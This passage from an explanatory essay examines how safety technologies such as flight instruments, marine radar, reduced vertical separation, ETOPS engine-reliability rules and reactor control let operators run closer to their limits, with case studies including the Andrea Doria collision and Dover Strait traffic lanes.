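Air travel grew as its operating limits fell. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers worldwide in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, more than fourteen times as many. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight was one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 and one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, about 39 times lower. The risk fell faster than traffic grew, so total deaths fell too, by roughly 60% on these figures.

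Instruments account for only some of this. Jet engines fail less often than piston engines, airliners have since gained weather radar and alarms that warn of rising ground, and crews train in simulators. But a modern airline timetable would be hard to run if planes had to stay in sight of the ground, so much of the extra flying depends on instruments. It came without the rise in deaths that followed the introduction of the miners' safety lamp.

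### Private pilots who fly into cloud

The old accident still happens in private flying. American private pilots have a little under one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. The world's airlines had seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, according to their trade association, IATA. At about two hours a flight, that is less than a hundredth of the private rate per hour.

Many private pilots are licensed to fly only where they can see. When they fly into cloud anyway, they are in much the same position as the Illinois volunteers, though usually with a working artificial horizon. AOPA says these accidents are a small share of crashes in private flying but a disproportionate share of the deaths. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, counted 184 fatal crashes between 2010 and 2019 in which disorientation played a part.

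One of the best-known cases came just afterwards, in January 2020, when a helicopter carrying the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight other people hit a hillside near Los Angeles. The pilot had entered cloud while flying by sight, and he told a controller that he was climbing when he was descending. He was qualified to fly on instruments and the helicopter had them, but his company had no approval to fly passengers in cloud, and he had little recent practice at it. Airlines avoid such accidents mostly by taking the choice away from the pilot. A crew that lacks the approval, the practice or the working equipment doesn't start the approach. A private pilot decides alone, often with family on board and pressure to arrive on time.

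In 1954, Bryan and colleagues also reported that the experts they consulted could not understand why a businessman would spend thousands of dollars on a plane with a full instrument panel, a radio and even an autopilot, and then refuse to pay for lessons in using them.

In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board compared about 8,000 light aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, some with ordinary dials and some with computer screens that combine the instruments. The planes with screens were no safer overall and had a higher rate of fatal accidents. Their pilots also made longer trips and flew more in cloud, so harder flying, rather than carelessness, presumably explains some of the difference. The comparison can't separate the two, because people who planned long trips in bad weather had more reason to buy the screens.

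## Marine radar and speed in fog

Pilots could not stay in cloud for long without instruments, but ships had always sailed in fog. A ship stays upright without a horizon and holds its course by compass, so the main danger is hitting something, and the law required ships to slow down. After the Second World War merchant ships began to carry radar, which detects other ships miles beyond what anyone on board can see. This gave their captains, or masters, a reason to think they could keep up their speed.

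### What a dot on the screen leaves out

A radar set sends out radio pulses from a turning aerial and times the echoes. The echo time gives an object's distance, and the aerial's direction gives its bearing. The object appears as a dot on a screen, usually with the ship itself at the centre. As Pansmith (1971) explained in a US Coast Guard magazine, the dot shows only the object's position at one instant.

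Suppose a ship going at 18 knots (nautical miles an hour, so about 33 km/h) picks up an echo 12 nautical miles directly ahead. The echo could come from an anchored lightship, a ship going the same way at the same speed, or a liner approaching at 22 knots. Six minutes later the lightship would be 10.2 miles away, the ship ahead still 12, and the liner 8. To tell which it is, an officer has to take timed readings and plot them on paper to allow for his own ship's movement.

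The plot also shows how close the other ship will pass. If its compass bearing hardly changes while the distance shrinks, the two ships are on a collision course. But the plot is right only while both ships hold their course and speed, and a turn may take several minutes to show up on it.

### Moderate speed

The collision rules already required a "moderate speed" in fog. This generally meant that a ship should be able to stop within half the distance its crew could see, leaving the other half for an oncoming ship. Wylie writes in *Professional Notes, Notebook and Progress* that an 18,000-ton tanker with its engines full astern typically needed a mile to stop from 15 knots but only a quarter of a mile from 7 knots. With half a mile of visibility, the tanker should therefore have gone at about 7 knots, less than half its usual speed.

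Passenger liners ignored this. An engineer who had made some 200 Atlantic crossings wrote in a U.S. Naval Institute magazine that he could not remember a ship slowing down for fog in the open sea. The bridge ordered the engine room to stand by and extra engineers came on duty, but the propellers kept turning just as fast. Companies published schedules a year ahead that assumed nearly the ship's top speed, so a master could not make up lost time. A late arrival cost thousands of dollars an hour in idle dockworkers, and if the master blamed fog, the company would point to other ships that had arrived on time.

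Radar did not change the rule on speed in fog. *Radar, Collisions, and the Rules of the Road* (Taussig, 1949) reports that courts could blame a master for not using radar, and that an American court had already warned that a ship with radar should use it in fog. By then there had been some twenty collisions involving radar. A master could not use radar as an excuse for speed, since an insurers' letter quoted in the paper called it "such a limited substitute for a man's eyes and ears".

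### The Andrea Doria and the Stockholm

On the evening of 25 July 1956 the Italian liner Andrea Doria was heading west towards New York. Her master said that fog had set in at 3 p.m. According to Professional Mariner, he reduced speed from 23 knots to 21.8, which would have added only about 26 minutes to the last 180 miles before the pilot station. VMSS's *Disaster at Sea* says that she passed within a mile of the Nantucket lightship without anyone seeing it. In visibility that poor she should have been going slowly enough to stop within half a mile. A much smaller cargo ship on Wylie's list needed 0.62 miles to stop from 16 knots.

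The Swedish liner Stockholm was coming the other way at 18 knots. Her owners later said she had about two miles of visibility, which the Italian owners denied. She was north of the recommended eastbound route, which saved her time, but neither company had signed the agreement that set those routes.

The Andrea Doria's officers picked up the Stockholm on radar at 17 miles, which gave them about 25 minutes at a closing speed of about 40 knots. They expected the other ship to pass about a mile away on their right, according to PBS. The Stockholm's third officer, alone in charge on her bridge, picked up the Andrea Doria at what he took to be 12 miles. He plotted her, as he should have, and concluded that she would pass on his left, so the officers of at least one ship were wrong.

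Small errors can produce this sort of disagreement when two ships meet almost head-on. Each officer measured the other ship's direction from his own bow, which swings a little. At 12 miles, an error of one degree shifts the other ship's apparent position sideways by about 390 metres, so a swing of a few degrees is enough to make her appear on the wrong side. Professional Mariner favors the explanation of Richard Cahill, a captain who wrote a book on collisions, that the Andrea Doria was slightly to the Stockholm's right and that radar error and the swinging bow hid this.

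PBS reports another theory, that the officer had his radar on a five-mile scale and read it as fifteen. An echo four-fifths of the way out from the centre would have been 4 miles away, not 12, leaving him six minutes instead of eighteen. The surviving times cannot show whether this theory is right. *Disaster at Sea* puts the 12-mile sighting at about 10:40 p.m., but ships that far apart would have met before eleven, and the collision came at about 11:09. PBS puts the first sighting at 11:06, when the ships were about two miles apart.

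The Stockholm turned right to widen the gap. In Cahill's account, her officer had not yet seen the Andrea Doria by eye. The Andrea Doria's master turned hard left when he saw the other ship's lights. The Stockholm had been heading east and the Andrea Doria west, so both turned south. The Stockholm's bow tore into the Andrea Doria's side. Of the 1,706 people on the Andrea Doria, 46 died, as did five of the Stockholm's crew.

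### No verdict, and sixteen other collisions

No court decided who was to blame, because the owners settled after the officers had given evidence. According to Jar Torre (2012), in *El capitán que murió de pena*, the US Coast Guard issued no report and Italy never published its inquiry. The judgement that over-reliance on radar was a major culprit therefore comes from later commentators, although Sieg (2018), in *Remembering the Andrea Doria*, writes that it "was determined" to be one. The judgement is reasonable, since both crews had ample warning and open sea in which to turn away.

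Wylie, a retired Royal Navy captain, looked for a pattern in sixteen well-documented collisions in fog. Both ships were using radar in eleven of them, and only one was in the other five. Nearly half of the ships stayed at full or nearly full speed until the collision or just before it. Only one or two kept even a simple timed record of distances and bearings, so most were using radar without the plot that makes it useful.

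He also described how an officer who seems careful can steer into a collision. In his example, based on real cases, the officer on ship B sees ship A 15.4 miles away, slightly to the left, and turns 5 degrees to the right to give it room. A then appears closer to B's bow again, so the officer makes another small turn, and later two more. Each turn makes A appear further to the left because B's bow has swung away. A is crossing ahead of B, and each small turn keeps B on course to meet it. A's compass bearing changes only from 107.5 to 111 degrees in the first half hour, while the distance between the ships falls by more than half.

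According to Wylie, large ships needed about a mile and a half to avoid a collision with even the most drastic turn. An officer also needed at least three minutes to judge the situation, and in that time ships closing at 30 knots cover another mile and a half. He therefore told masters to finish slowing down before the other ship came within three miles, or further off if the ships were closing faster. For the Andrea Doria and the Stockholm, his rule of thumb gives about four miles.

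He thought the ships in his sample were behaving in a way that would be "highly improbable without radar". That would be risk compensation, but the sample cannot prove it because it contains only collisions. Nobody counted the ships that kept up speed with radar and passed safely, or the ships that would have hit something without it. Official reports of speed are also doubtful. After the Andrea Doria sank, the liner Île de France reported a reduced speed of 17 knots in the fog, but the engineer calculated that she had covered 225 miles in ten hours.

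### Did owners turn radar into faster schedules?

In *Normal Accidents* (1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow called shipping an "error-inducing system". He blamed the way its parts fit together, including economic pressure, crew organisation, insurance and weak international regulation, rather than any one group. Economic pressure matters most for radar. Perrow argued that when a device makes fog less risky, owners set faster schedules and masters come under pressure to keep to them. He illustrates this pressure with the tanker Torrey Canyon, whose master took a short cut through the Scilly Isles in 1967 to save six hours, because missing the tide would have meant waiting five days. The ship hit rocks at full speed and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow also describes "noncollision course collisions", in which ships that would have passed safely turn into each other. The Andrea Doria's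 collision was probably one of these.

The engineer agreed about the pressure but not about radar. He said liners went just as fast before they had it, and the Queen Mary and the Normandie were already keeping thirty-knot schedules. If he was right, radar did not make the fastest ships faster, and may have made a reckless habit somewhat safer. Perrow's argument is more plausible for cargo ships and tankers, which had more reason to slow down in the past. But the engineer's experience was with liners, and nobody seems to have recorded cargo ships' speeds in fog before and after radar.

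Collision figures offer an indirect test. Phillips's *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea* (1975) reports 60 collisions in the English Channel area in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight. Phillips suggests that radar was quite likely to blame, because masters took more risk than the equipment justified, and that ships would do better to go back to foghorns.

This goes much too far. Many ships already had radar in the first period, so the figures don't compare the Channel with and without it. Collisions also rise roughly with the square of the number of ships in an area if ships take no avoiding action, according to *Statistics of Ship Collisions*, a paper in the Journal of Navigation. A 25% increase in traffic would therefore be enough to explain the whole rise, and in 1971 a committee of navigation experts said that nobody had reliable traffic figures.

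Other figures give Perrow less support. *The Statistics of Collisions at Sea* (1963) reports 1.2 collisions for each day of fog in north-west European waters in 1959, a rate that was not rising significantly. *The Circumstances of Sea Collisions* (Cockcroft, 1982) uses Lloyd's casualty reports to count collisions worldwide outside harbours and rivers, and finds 359 in 1956–60, 404 in 1966–70 and about 334 in 1976–80. The world's merchant fleet grew considerably after the war, so collisions per ship probably fell.

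None of these series starts before radar, so they cannot show its initial effect, but they make it unlikely that the spread of radar caused a large rise in total collisions. Radar also left the danger of fog largely in place. Of 732 collisions for which Cockcroft had details, 68% happened in visibility of less than two miles, although ships spend only a small part of their time in such conditions. He estimated that poor visibility made a collision several hundred times more likely when ships met head-on or nearly so.

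### New rules and automatic plotting

The collision rules of 1948 did not mention radar. An international conference in 1960 added a radar annex, which came into force in 1965. The annex warned against making assumptions from scanty information and against a series of small turns, and ships still had to go at a moderate speed in fog.

The rules agreed in 1972, in force since 1977, replaced "moderate speed" with a "safe speed" that ships must keep in all conditions. Masters with radar must consider its limitations, the range scale they are using and the number of ships it shows, and must plot echoes or do something equivalent. In fog, a ship that detects another ahead of it by radar alone should avoid turning left unless it is overtaking the other ship. This would have ruled out a left turn by the Andrea Doria on radar evidence, but not the Stockholm's turn to the right. Cockcroft noted that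 several collisions had happened because one ship turned right when the two would otherwise have passed safely, right side to right side.

Governments also made radar training more systematic, and manufacturers automated the plotting. The first commercial automatic plotter went to sea in 1969. Automatic plotters follow each echo and calculate the other ship's course, speed and closest approach, so officers no longer have to do the work that most of Wylie's officers had skipped. But the plotters still need time to follow an echo, and an officer who trusts their figures may see less reason to slow down.

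Some ships still go fast in fog. SWZ Maritime's *Near vessel collision in fog* (2026) describes a group of vessels sailing in formation when visibility was perhaps 100 to 200 metres. One was doing about 30 knots, fast enough to cover 200 metres in 13 seconds. Its crew saw an echo on the radar but could not tell what it was or which way it was moving. They passed about seven metres behind another vessel.

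### Traffic lanes in the Dover Strait

Ships in the Dover Strait began to follow one-way lanes in 1967, at first voluntarily. Nearly three-quarters of the fog collisions that Cockcroft could classify were between ships meeting head-on or nearly so, and lanes keep most of these ships apart. Ships travelling in the same direction also have more time to react to each other. Two ships meeting head-on at 18 knots each close at 36 knots, so a radar echo 5 miles away leaves about eight minutes. A ship at 18 knots overtaking one at 15 closes at only 3 knots, so the same echo leaves 100 minutes.

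At first the lanes seemed to do little. These counts use slightly different areas, so small differences between them mean nothing.

| Period | Lanes | Collisions | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–60 | none | 60 | 12 |
| May 1964–May 1967 | none | 30 | 9.7 |
| June 1967–June 1970 | voluntary | 37 | 12 |
| 1976–80 | compulsory from 1977 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 1999–2001 | compulsory | 13 | 4.3 |

The middle pair comes from *Case for Revision of Routing*, which called for changes to the scheme. Supporters of the scheme replied that there had been more fog after 1967 and that collisions per day of fog had fallen by about 20%. Black (1971) tested that claim in *Collisions in the Dover Strait*. The rate already seemed to be falling before the lanes were introduced, so he fitted a sloping line to the figures and allowed it to jump in 1967. The best fit had a tiny upward jump, far too small to be significant,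 so there was no evidence yet that the lanes had had any effect.

One reason was that some masters ignored the one-way lanes. According to *Traffic Separation in the Dover Strait* (1971), written by the committee that had no traffic figures, 70% of collisions since 1967 had happened inside the lanes. Of these, 60% seemed to involve ships travelling in opposite directions, so one of them was probably going the wrong way.

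In early 1971 a tanker exploded after a collision in the Dover Strait, and other ships ran into the wreckage. HM Coastguard's *The three channel disasters that gave rise to modern Vessel Traffic Services* reports 64 deaths at sea in four months. Britain and France began monitoring the strait with shore-based radar, and in 1977 the traffic lanes became compulsory for all ships.

The later figures come from Cockcroft's *The Dover Strait Traffic Separation Scheme* (2004), which corrected an article that had spread the 16 collisions over twenty years instead of five. Even with this correction, the number fell by nearly three-quarters. The lanes were probably the main cause, but shore radar, better training and fewer foggy days also helped. Off Japan, where there were no internationally approved lanes, collisions were by then much more common than off any other coast, which also suggests that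 the lanes mattered. Progress was uneven, though, and Dare and Lewison's *The Recent Casualty Record in the Dover Strait* reported six collisions in the first half of 1979 alone.

Masters can still use radar to go faster in a lane, but both crews have far more time to notice a mistake when one ship is overtaking another. Ferries crossing the strait do not get this benefit because they cross both lanes. Even so, Cockcroft found no record in 25 years of a clear-weather collision between ships crossing at a broad angle in the narrow part of the strait. He thought officers kept a better lookout in heavy traffic, perhaps with the master on the bridge.

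## Closer aircraft spacing and longer ocean flights under a fixed risk limit

Ships' masters largely decided for themselves how much faster to sail with radar, but aviation regulators have twice made that kind of decision themselves. They let airliners fly closer together as instruments measured height more accurately, and let twin-engine airliners fly further from an airport as engines grew more reliable. Each time, they set conditions on how much extra risk they would accept.

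### Thirteen flight levels instead of seven

Cruising airliners keep to fixed heights called flight levels. Air pressure falls more slowly with height where the air is thin, so a pressure error that throws an altimeter off by 27 feet near the ground throws it off by about 90 feet at 35,000 feet. Controllers therefore used to keep planes 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet, twice the gap they used lower down.

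Once better altimeters and autopilots let aircraft hold height more accurately, regulators halved the required vertical spacing between aircraft flying at 29,000 to 41,000 feet, first over the North Atlantic in 1997 and later in most of the world. This change, called the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), raised the number of flight levels in that range from seven to thirteen. When ICAO (2008), the United Nations aviation agency, planned the change for Africa, it called the extra levels the most cost-effective way to cope with growing traffic.

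Airlines also save fuel. A jet's most efficient height rises as the plane burns fuel and gets lighter. Neighbouring levels usually carry traffic in opposite directions, so the levels open to an eastbound plane used to be 4,000 feet apart and are now 2,000 feet apart. If a suitable level is free, a plane can now stay within 1,000 feet of its best height, compared with 2,000 feet before.

### The target level of safety

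A target level of safety is a maximum accident rate that a regulator fixes in advance and that any new way of operating must meet. For RVSM, ICAO's separation panel set the target at 5 fatal accidents per billion flying hours from collisions due to loss of vertical spacing. Errors in the aircraft's own height-keeping may cause no more than 2.5 of those 5. The rest allows for mistakes by pilots and controllers.

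Crashes are too rare for anyone to check such a limit by counting them. Planes in the Asia-Pacific region fly about 15 million hours a year at these heights, so a risk exactly at the limit would mean about one accident every 13 years on average. Monitoring agencies therefore estimate the risk from smaller errors, as the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) explains.

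Their method, the Reich model, treats each plane as a box. Two planes collide only if their boxes overlap in length, width and height at the same moment. If a plane passes six others an hour and takes a minute to pass each, it overlaps another plane lengthwise for a tenth of the time. The model combines that share with the shares for the other two directions:

collisions per hour = pₓ p_y p_z (1/tₓ + 1/t_y + 1/t_z),

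where each p is the share of time that planes overlap in one direction and each t is how long such an overlap lasts. When two jets meet head-on, the lengthwise overlap lasts about a quarter of a second, so 1/tₓ is by far the largest term. The chance of a collision each time they pass is then roughly p_y × p_z. Satellite navigation has raised p_y, because planes on the same route now follow almost exactly the same line, so their safety depends more than before on p_z, the chance that they are at the same height.

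The chance that two planes overlap vertically depends very strongly on how well they hold their height. Suppose each plane is 50 feet tall and its height errors follow a bell curve. This example is invented, but the same arithmetic works with real figures.

| Gap between levels | Typical height error (standard deviation) | Chance of vertical overlap when two planes pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 235 feet | about 1.9 in a billion |
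| 1,000 feet | 235 feet | about 1 in 750 |
| 1,000 feet | 113 feet | about 1.4 in a billion |

If a plane passed directly over or under one oncoming plane an hour on the next level, the first and third rows would meet the height-keeping limit of 2.5 in a billion. In the second row, where regulators halve the gap without better equipment, the risk would be about half a million times the limit.

Real height errors don't neatly follow a bell curve. A few planes have badly wrong altimeters, and these planes can account for much of the risk. Pilots and controllers can't see the error, because the plane's transponder reports the same wrong height to the ground.

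### Who may fly there, and who checks

A national aviation authority has to confirm that a plane's altimeters meet the standard and that its crew has the right training. According to SKYbrary's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minima (RVSM)*, the airline then marks its flight plans with a "W" to show approval. Regional monitoring agencies compare those flight plans with the list of approved planes.

The agencies also measure each plane's true height without relying on its altimeter. Some use ground stations that time the plane's radio signals, and others use satellite positions that the plane broadcasts. *Developments in Aircraft RVSM Height Monitoring in Europe* (Lewis, 2025), written by the European agency's manager, puts the operating cost of the ground stations at less than €1 per result. A sample of each operator's planes must pass such a check about every two years.

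These checks find bad altimeters. According to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), from its monitoring group for Asia and the Pacific, agencies covering North America and the Pacific identified 278 planes with large altimeter errors between 2016 and 2026. A growing share of these were private planes on international flights.

The system has gaps, though. When the Pacific agency looked at 96,318 flights from December 2025, it found 18 planes with no valid approval on record. Most were paperwork problems, which left five classed as unapproved, though Australia's agency then reported that the suspect aircraft it was responsible for did have approval. Height checks were overdue for 48% of the planes India needed to have measured and 32% of Pakistan's.

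### What the monitoring found in 2025

ICAO's estimates for 2025, in fatal accidents per billion flying hours, are:

| Source of risk | Limit | Asia | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height-keeping by the aircraft | 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Mistakes by crews and controllers, and other operational errors | no separate limit | 0.71 | 5.45 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.55 | 5.67 |

The risk from the equipment that made closer spacing possible is well inside the limit in both areas. But the Pacific is over the total limit because of operational errors, especially when one control centre hands a plane to the next. A centre may clear a plane to a new level and forget to tell the next centre, which then expects the plane at a different level. *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), from Malaysia's aviation regulator, CAAM, warned airlines and controllers about this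 kind of mistake.

Such mistakes would also be dangerous with a 2,000-foot gap, so the Pacific figure is weak evidence against halving the gap. Controllers have also made progress. Between mainland North America and Hawaii, the estimated risk fell from 15.1 to 6.4 in a year, though that is still over the limit. After one plane spent 64 minutes at a level that hadn't been properly coordinated, the control service changed its software and retrained its staff.

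Low risk estimates deserve some suspicion because they depend on people reporting their own mistakes. In 2025 Indonesia reported one height or route deviation for every 4,349 flying hours, while the rest of Southeast Asia reported one for every 46,259. Indonesian airspace may be harder to manage, but the region's monitoring agency suspects that some countries under-report. Southeast Asia's estimated total risk is 1.8, including about 0.46 from operational errors. If controllers reported only a tenth of the actual operational risk, the true total would be about 6, which is over the limit.

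Researchers are now considering a vertical gap of 500 feet, which would require planes to measure their height by satellite. Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, found that this could in theory meet the target by a small margin. But people can jam or fake satellite signals, and collision-avoidance systems would need changes. A limit on collisions also doesn't cover the risk from the turbulence planes leave behind them. Bauer and Koloschin (2025) point out that few studies have measured this risk at cruising height and that pilots' reports of it are limited, so regulators would have little data to judge a smaller gap.

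### How far a twin-engine plane may fly from an airport

If one engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the plane depends on the other until it lands. From 1953, US rules required these planes to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at one-engine speed. This ruled out direct routes across many oceans. The same rule covered three-engine planes until 1964, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

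In the 1970s and 1980s engines became much more reliable, and airlines asked for longer limits. The FAA relaxed the rule in steps under a programme called ETOPS (extended operations). From the third step on, it based each approval on how often engines shut down in flight across all planes in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the required rates. The last column shows the chance of losing both engines on a ten-hour flight, assuming they fail independently.

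| Longest time from an airport | First allowed | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1953 | no figure | – |
| 75 minutes | 1977, Caribbean only | no figure | – |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million |
| 207 minutes | 2000, North Pacific, if nearer airports were unavailable | 0.02 | 1 in 36 million |
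| Beyond 180 minutes (330 in this calculation) | 2007 | 0.01 | 1 in 91 million |

The 0.05 figure dates from 1988. Before that, the FAA had no numerical standard and required makers to fix each problem they found. Even with a rate of 0.05, the maker had to list repairs that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

The figure for 180 minutes is the chance that one engine stops multiplied by the chance that the other then stops before the aircraft lands. Two engines running for ten hours make 20 engine-hours, so at 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours the chance that one stops is 20 × 0.00002 = 0.0004, or one flight in 2,500. The other engine must then run for up to three hours, and its chance of stopping is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006. The product is 0.000000024, or about 1 in 42 million. This overstates the risk somewhat, because it assumes that the first engine always fails at the furthest point from an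 airport.

The shutdown rate enters the calculation twice, so halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA used the same reasoning in its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003). It multiplied route length by average distance to an airport by the square of the shutdown rate, and asked how far planes could fly without increasing the product. If the rate fell from 0.02 to 0.01, either the route length or the average distance to an airport could quadruple, or both could double. The FAA concluded that at a rate of 0.01, engine reliability need no longer limit how far planes could fly from an airport.

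Each airline also needed its own approval. A 120-minute approval normally required a year's experience with the same plane and engines, and a 180-minute approval required another year of flying under the 120-minute one. The FAA could shorten these periods. From the Boeing 777 onwards, manufacturers could also replace service experience with much more extensive testing before the plane entered service.

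### When both engines stop for the same reason

The calculation works only if the second failure is unrelated to the first. The FAA regards related failures as the bigger danger, and gives several examples:

- Mechanics fitted oil detectors wrongly on the engines of an Eastern Airlines three-engine jet, which nearly lost all of them.
- A Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over Alaska, which badly damaged all four engines.
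- An Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel in 1983 because ground staff had loaded too little.
- An Air Transat Airbus A330 leaked its fuel over the Atlantic in 2001 without the crew realising it, and glided to a landing in the Azores.

Suppose that one engine shutdown in a thousand has a cause that also stops the other engine. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, about one ten-hour flight in 5 million would lose both engines this way. That is 18 times the risk from unrelated failures in the last row of the table. Better engines also help less here, because halving the shutdown rate only halves this risk.

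The FAA therefore added rules for risks that the calculation leaves out. Normally the same mechanic may not work on both engines at once, crews must plan fuel for a loss of cabin pressure far from land, and newer planes must warn crews before fuel runs too low to reach an airport. A long diversion also gives a fire more time to spread. The FAA estimates one cargo fire per 10 million flying hours, so a ten-hour flight has about a one in a million chance of a fire, about 90 times the chance of losing both engines to unrelated failures at the strictest standard. A plane's fire suppression system must last for the longest diversion it may have to fly, plus 15 minutes.

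One engine's failure can also make the other more likely to fail, by putting extra strain on it. In 2018 Rolls-Royce told regulators that some of its Trent 1000 engines might fail if they ran at high power for too long after the other engine had stopped. The FAA cut the diversion-time limit for Boeing 787s with those engines from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). It later raised the limit to 180 minutes after improvements, according to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement*.

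### Why regulators could stay in control

Both systems count events that are common enough to measure and usually do no harm. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the 250,000 hours that the FAA normally wanted before approving a new plane would produce about five engine shutdowns. Regulators can act on shutdowns long before there are enough crashes to learn from.

With so few shutdowns, the rate is noisy. In the FAA's example, a ten-plane fleet with one shutdown in a year has a rate of 0.014, above the strictest limit, even if nothing is wrong with its engines. The FAA therefore won't withdraw an airline's approval for a high rate alone. It first looks for a cause the shutdowns share, and can then shorten the airline's time limit or withdraw its approval.

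Withdrawing approval is much easier for one engine type than for a whole ocean. The Trent 1000 limit affected only some of the world's 787s. In the Pacific, returning to 2,000-foot spacing would take six flight levels from every airline, including those whose crews had done nothing wrong, to reduce an estimated risk of one accident in about 46 years. The area's risk estimates were above the target from 2016 to 2019, and planes there still fly 1,000 feet apart. Airlines now depend on the extra levels, which makes the limit harder to enforce.

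ETOPS also gave manufacturers a commercial reason to build safer engines, because lower shutdown rates allowed longer routes. The FAA says that before the programme it considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, and that rates have since fallen to 0.01 or below. It credits ETOPS with much of the improvement. But engines might have improved anyway, and the FAA was judging its own programme.

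Even with a limit on the risk per flight, the total risk can rise as the number of flights grows. Twin-engine planes made fewer than 1,000 extended flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Thirty times as many flights, each with a quarter of the risk, would mean seven or eight times as many expected double engine failures. Even so, by the calculation above, 1,000 ten-hour flights a day with a 180-minute limit and a shutdown rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours would lose both engines to unrelated causes about once in 450 years.

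## Reactor control and running at higher power

A nuclear reactor cannot run steadily at any power unless people can control it. Reactors therefore had no cautious early stage like that of twin-engine airliners, which flew short routes for decades before better engines allowed longer ones. Once engineers could control the reaction, better instruments and calculations let owners run the same reactors at higher power.

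### Neutrons that arrive late

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, giving off heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the core or are absorbed by other materials, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. Power stays level when k is exactly 1, falls when k is below 1, and grows when k is above 1.

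In a typical water-cooled reactor, about 0.0001 seconds pass between one fission and the next in the chain, so there are 10,000 generations in a second. With k at 1.001, only 0.1% too high, power after one second would be

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

times what it was. No operator or motor could react in time.

Real reactors respond far more slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late. Some fragments of the split nuclei release a neutron when they decay, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. Physicists in Washington discovered these delayed neutrons in 1939, within months of learning about fission. The other 99.35%, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. The average time between generations is therefore

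0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds,

about 850 times as long as before. With k at 1.001, power takes about 0.085 / 0.001 = 85 seconds to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). A more exact calculation, which treats the quicker and slower delayed neutrons separately, gives about 55 seconds.

The average stops being useful when k is much higher. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone would give a factor of only 0.9945, so the chain would die out without the delayed neutrons and can grow only as they appear. At k = 1.01, the prompt neutrons can keep the chain growing by themselves.

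| k | Factor from prompt neutrons alone | Time for power to grow 2.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.9945 | about 55 seconds |
| 1.003 | 0.9965 | about 7 seconds |
| 1.01 | 1.0034 | about 0.03 seconds |

Operators can therefore control a reactor only while k stays less than about 0.0065 above 1.

### Rods, shutdown and heat

Control rods contain materials such as boron or cadmium that absorb neutrons. Pushing the rods into the core lowers k, and pulling them out raises it. Owners load enough fuel to last 18 to 24 months, so without absorbers a fresh core would have a k far above 1. Rods, boron dissolved in the water and absorbers mixed into the fuel bring k back to 1, and the core needs less of them as the fuel burns.

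To raise power, operators let k go slightly above 1, wait, and bring it back to 1. Steady power needs a k of exactly 1 whether the reactor is producing 1 megawatt or 3,000, so it needs control even at low power. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, produced only about half a watt but already had cadmium control rods and a separate emergency rod.

In most reactors, k also falls as the reactor heats up. Uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, absorbs more neutrons as soon as it warms. In a typical water-cooled reactor, a rise of roughly 40°C in the fuel cancels an excess of 0.001 in k. The water also slows neutrons down, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. Hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so k falls further. A small surge in power therefore tends to stop by itself before an operator does anything.

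In an emergency the shutdown system puts all the rods in at once, which engineers call a scram. In most pressurised water reactors, where the water in the core stays liquid, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. Cutting the current drops them into the core within two or three seconds. A power failure therefore shuts the reactor down, much as a burst hose stops a train with automatic air brakes. Boiling water reactors make steam in the core and push their rods up from below with stored pressure.

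These systems can fail. In February 1983, circuit breakers that should have cut the current to the rods at the Salem plant in New Jersey stuck twice in four days, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, then made plants add backup equipment.

Even after a successful scram, a reactor keeps producing heat because fission fragments go on decaying. This heat is about 6% of the reactor's full power just after shutdown and falls to around 1% after a few hours. At Fukushima in 2011, the control rods went in as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling pumps and three cores melted.

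### How a better flow meter raised the power limit

A reactor's licence limits the heat it may produce, about a third of which becomes electricity. To get a licence, the owner has to show by calculation that emergency cooling would keep the fuel from overheating if a large pipe broke. From 1974 the NRC's rules required most owners to assume in this calculation that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, in case the instruments read low. While preparing *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), the rule that relaxed this requirement, the NRC searched its records and found no explanation of why the margin was 2%.

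Operators calculate a reactor's power by multiplying the flow of water they pump in by the heat each kilogram carries away, so a 1% error in the measured flow causes an error of about 1% in the calculated power. Plants traditionally inferred the flow from the drop in pressure at a narrow section of pipe. An ultrasonic meter instead times sound pulses, which travel faster with the flow than against it.

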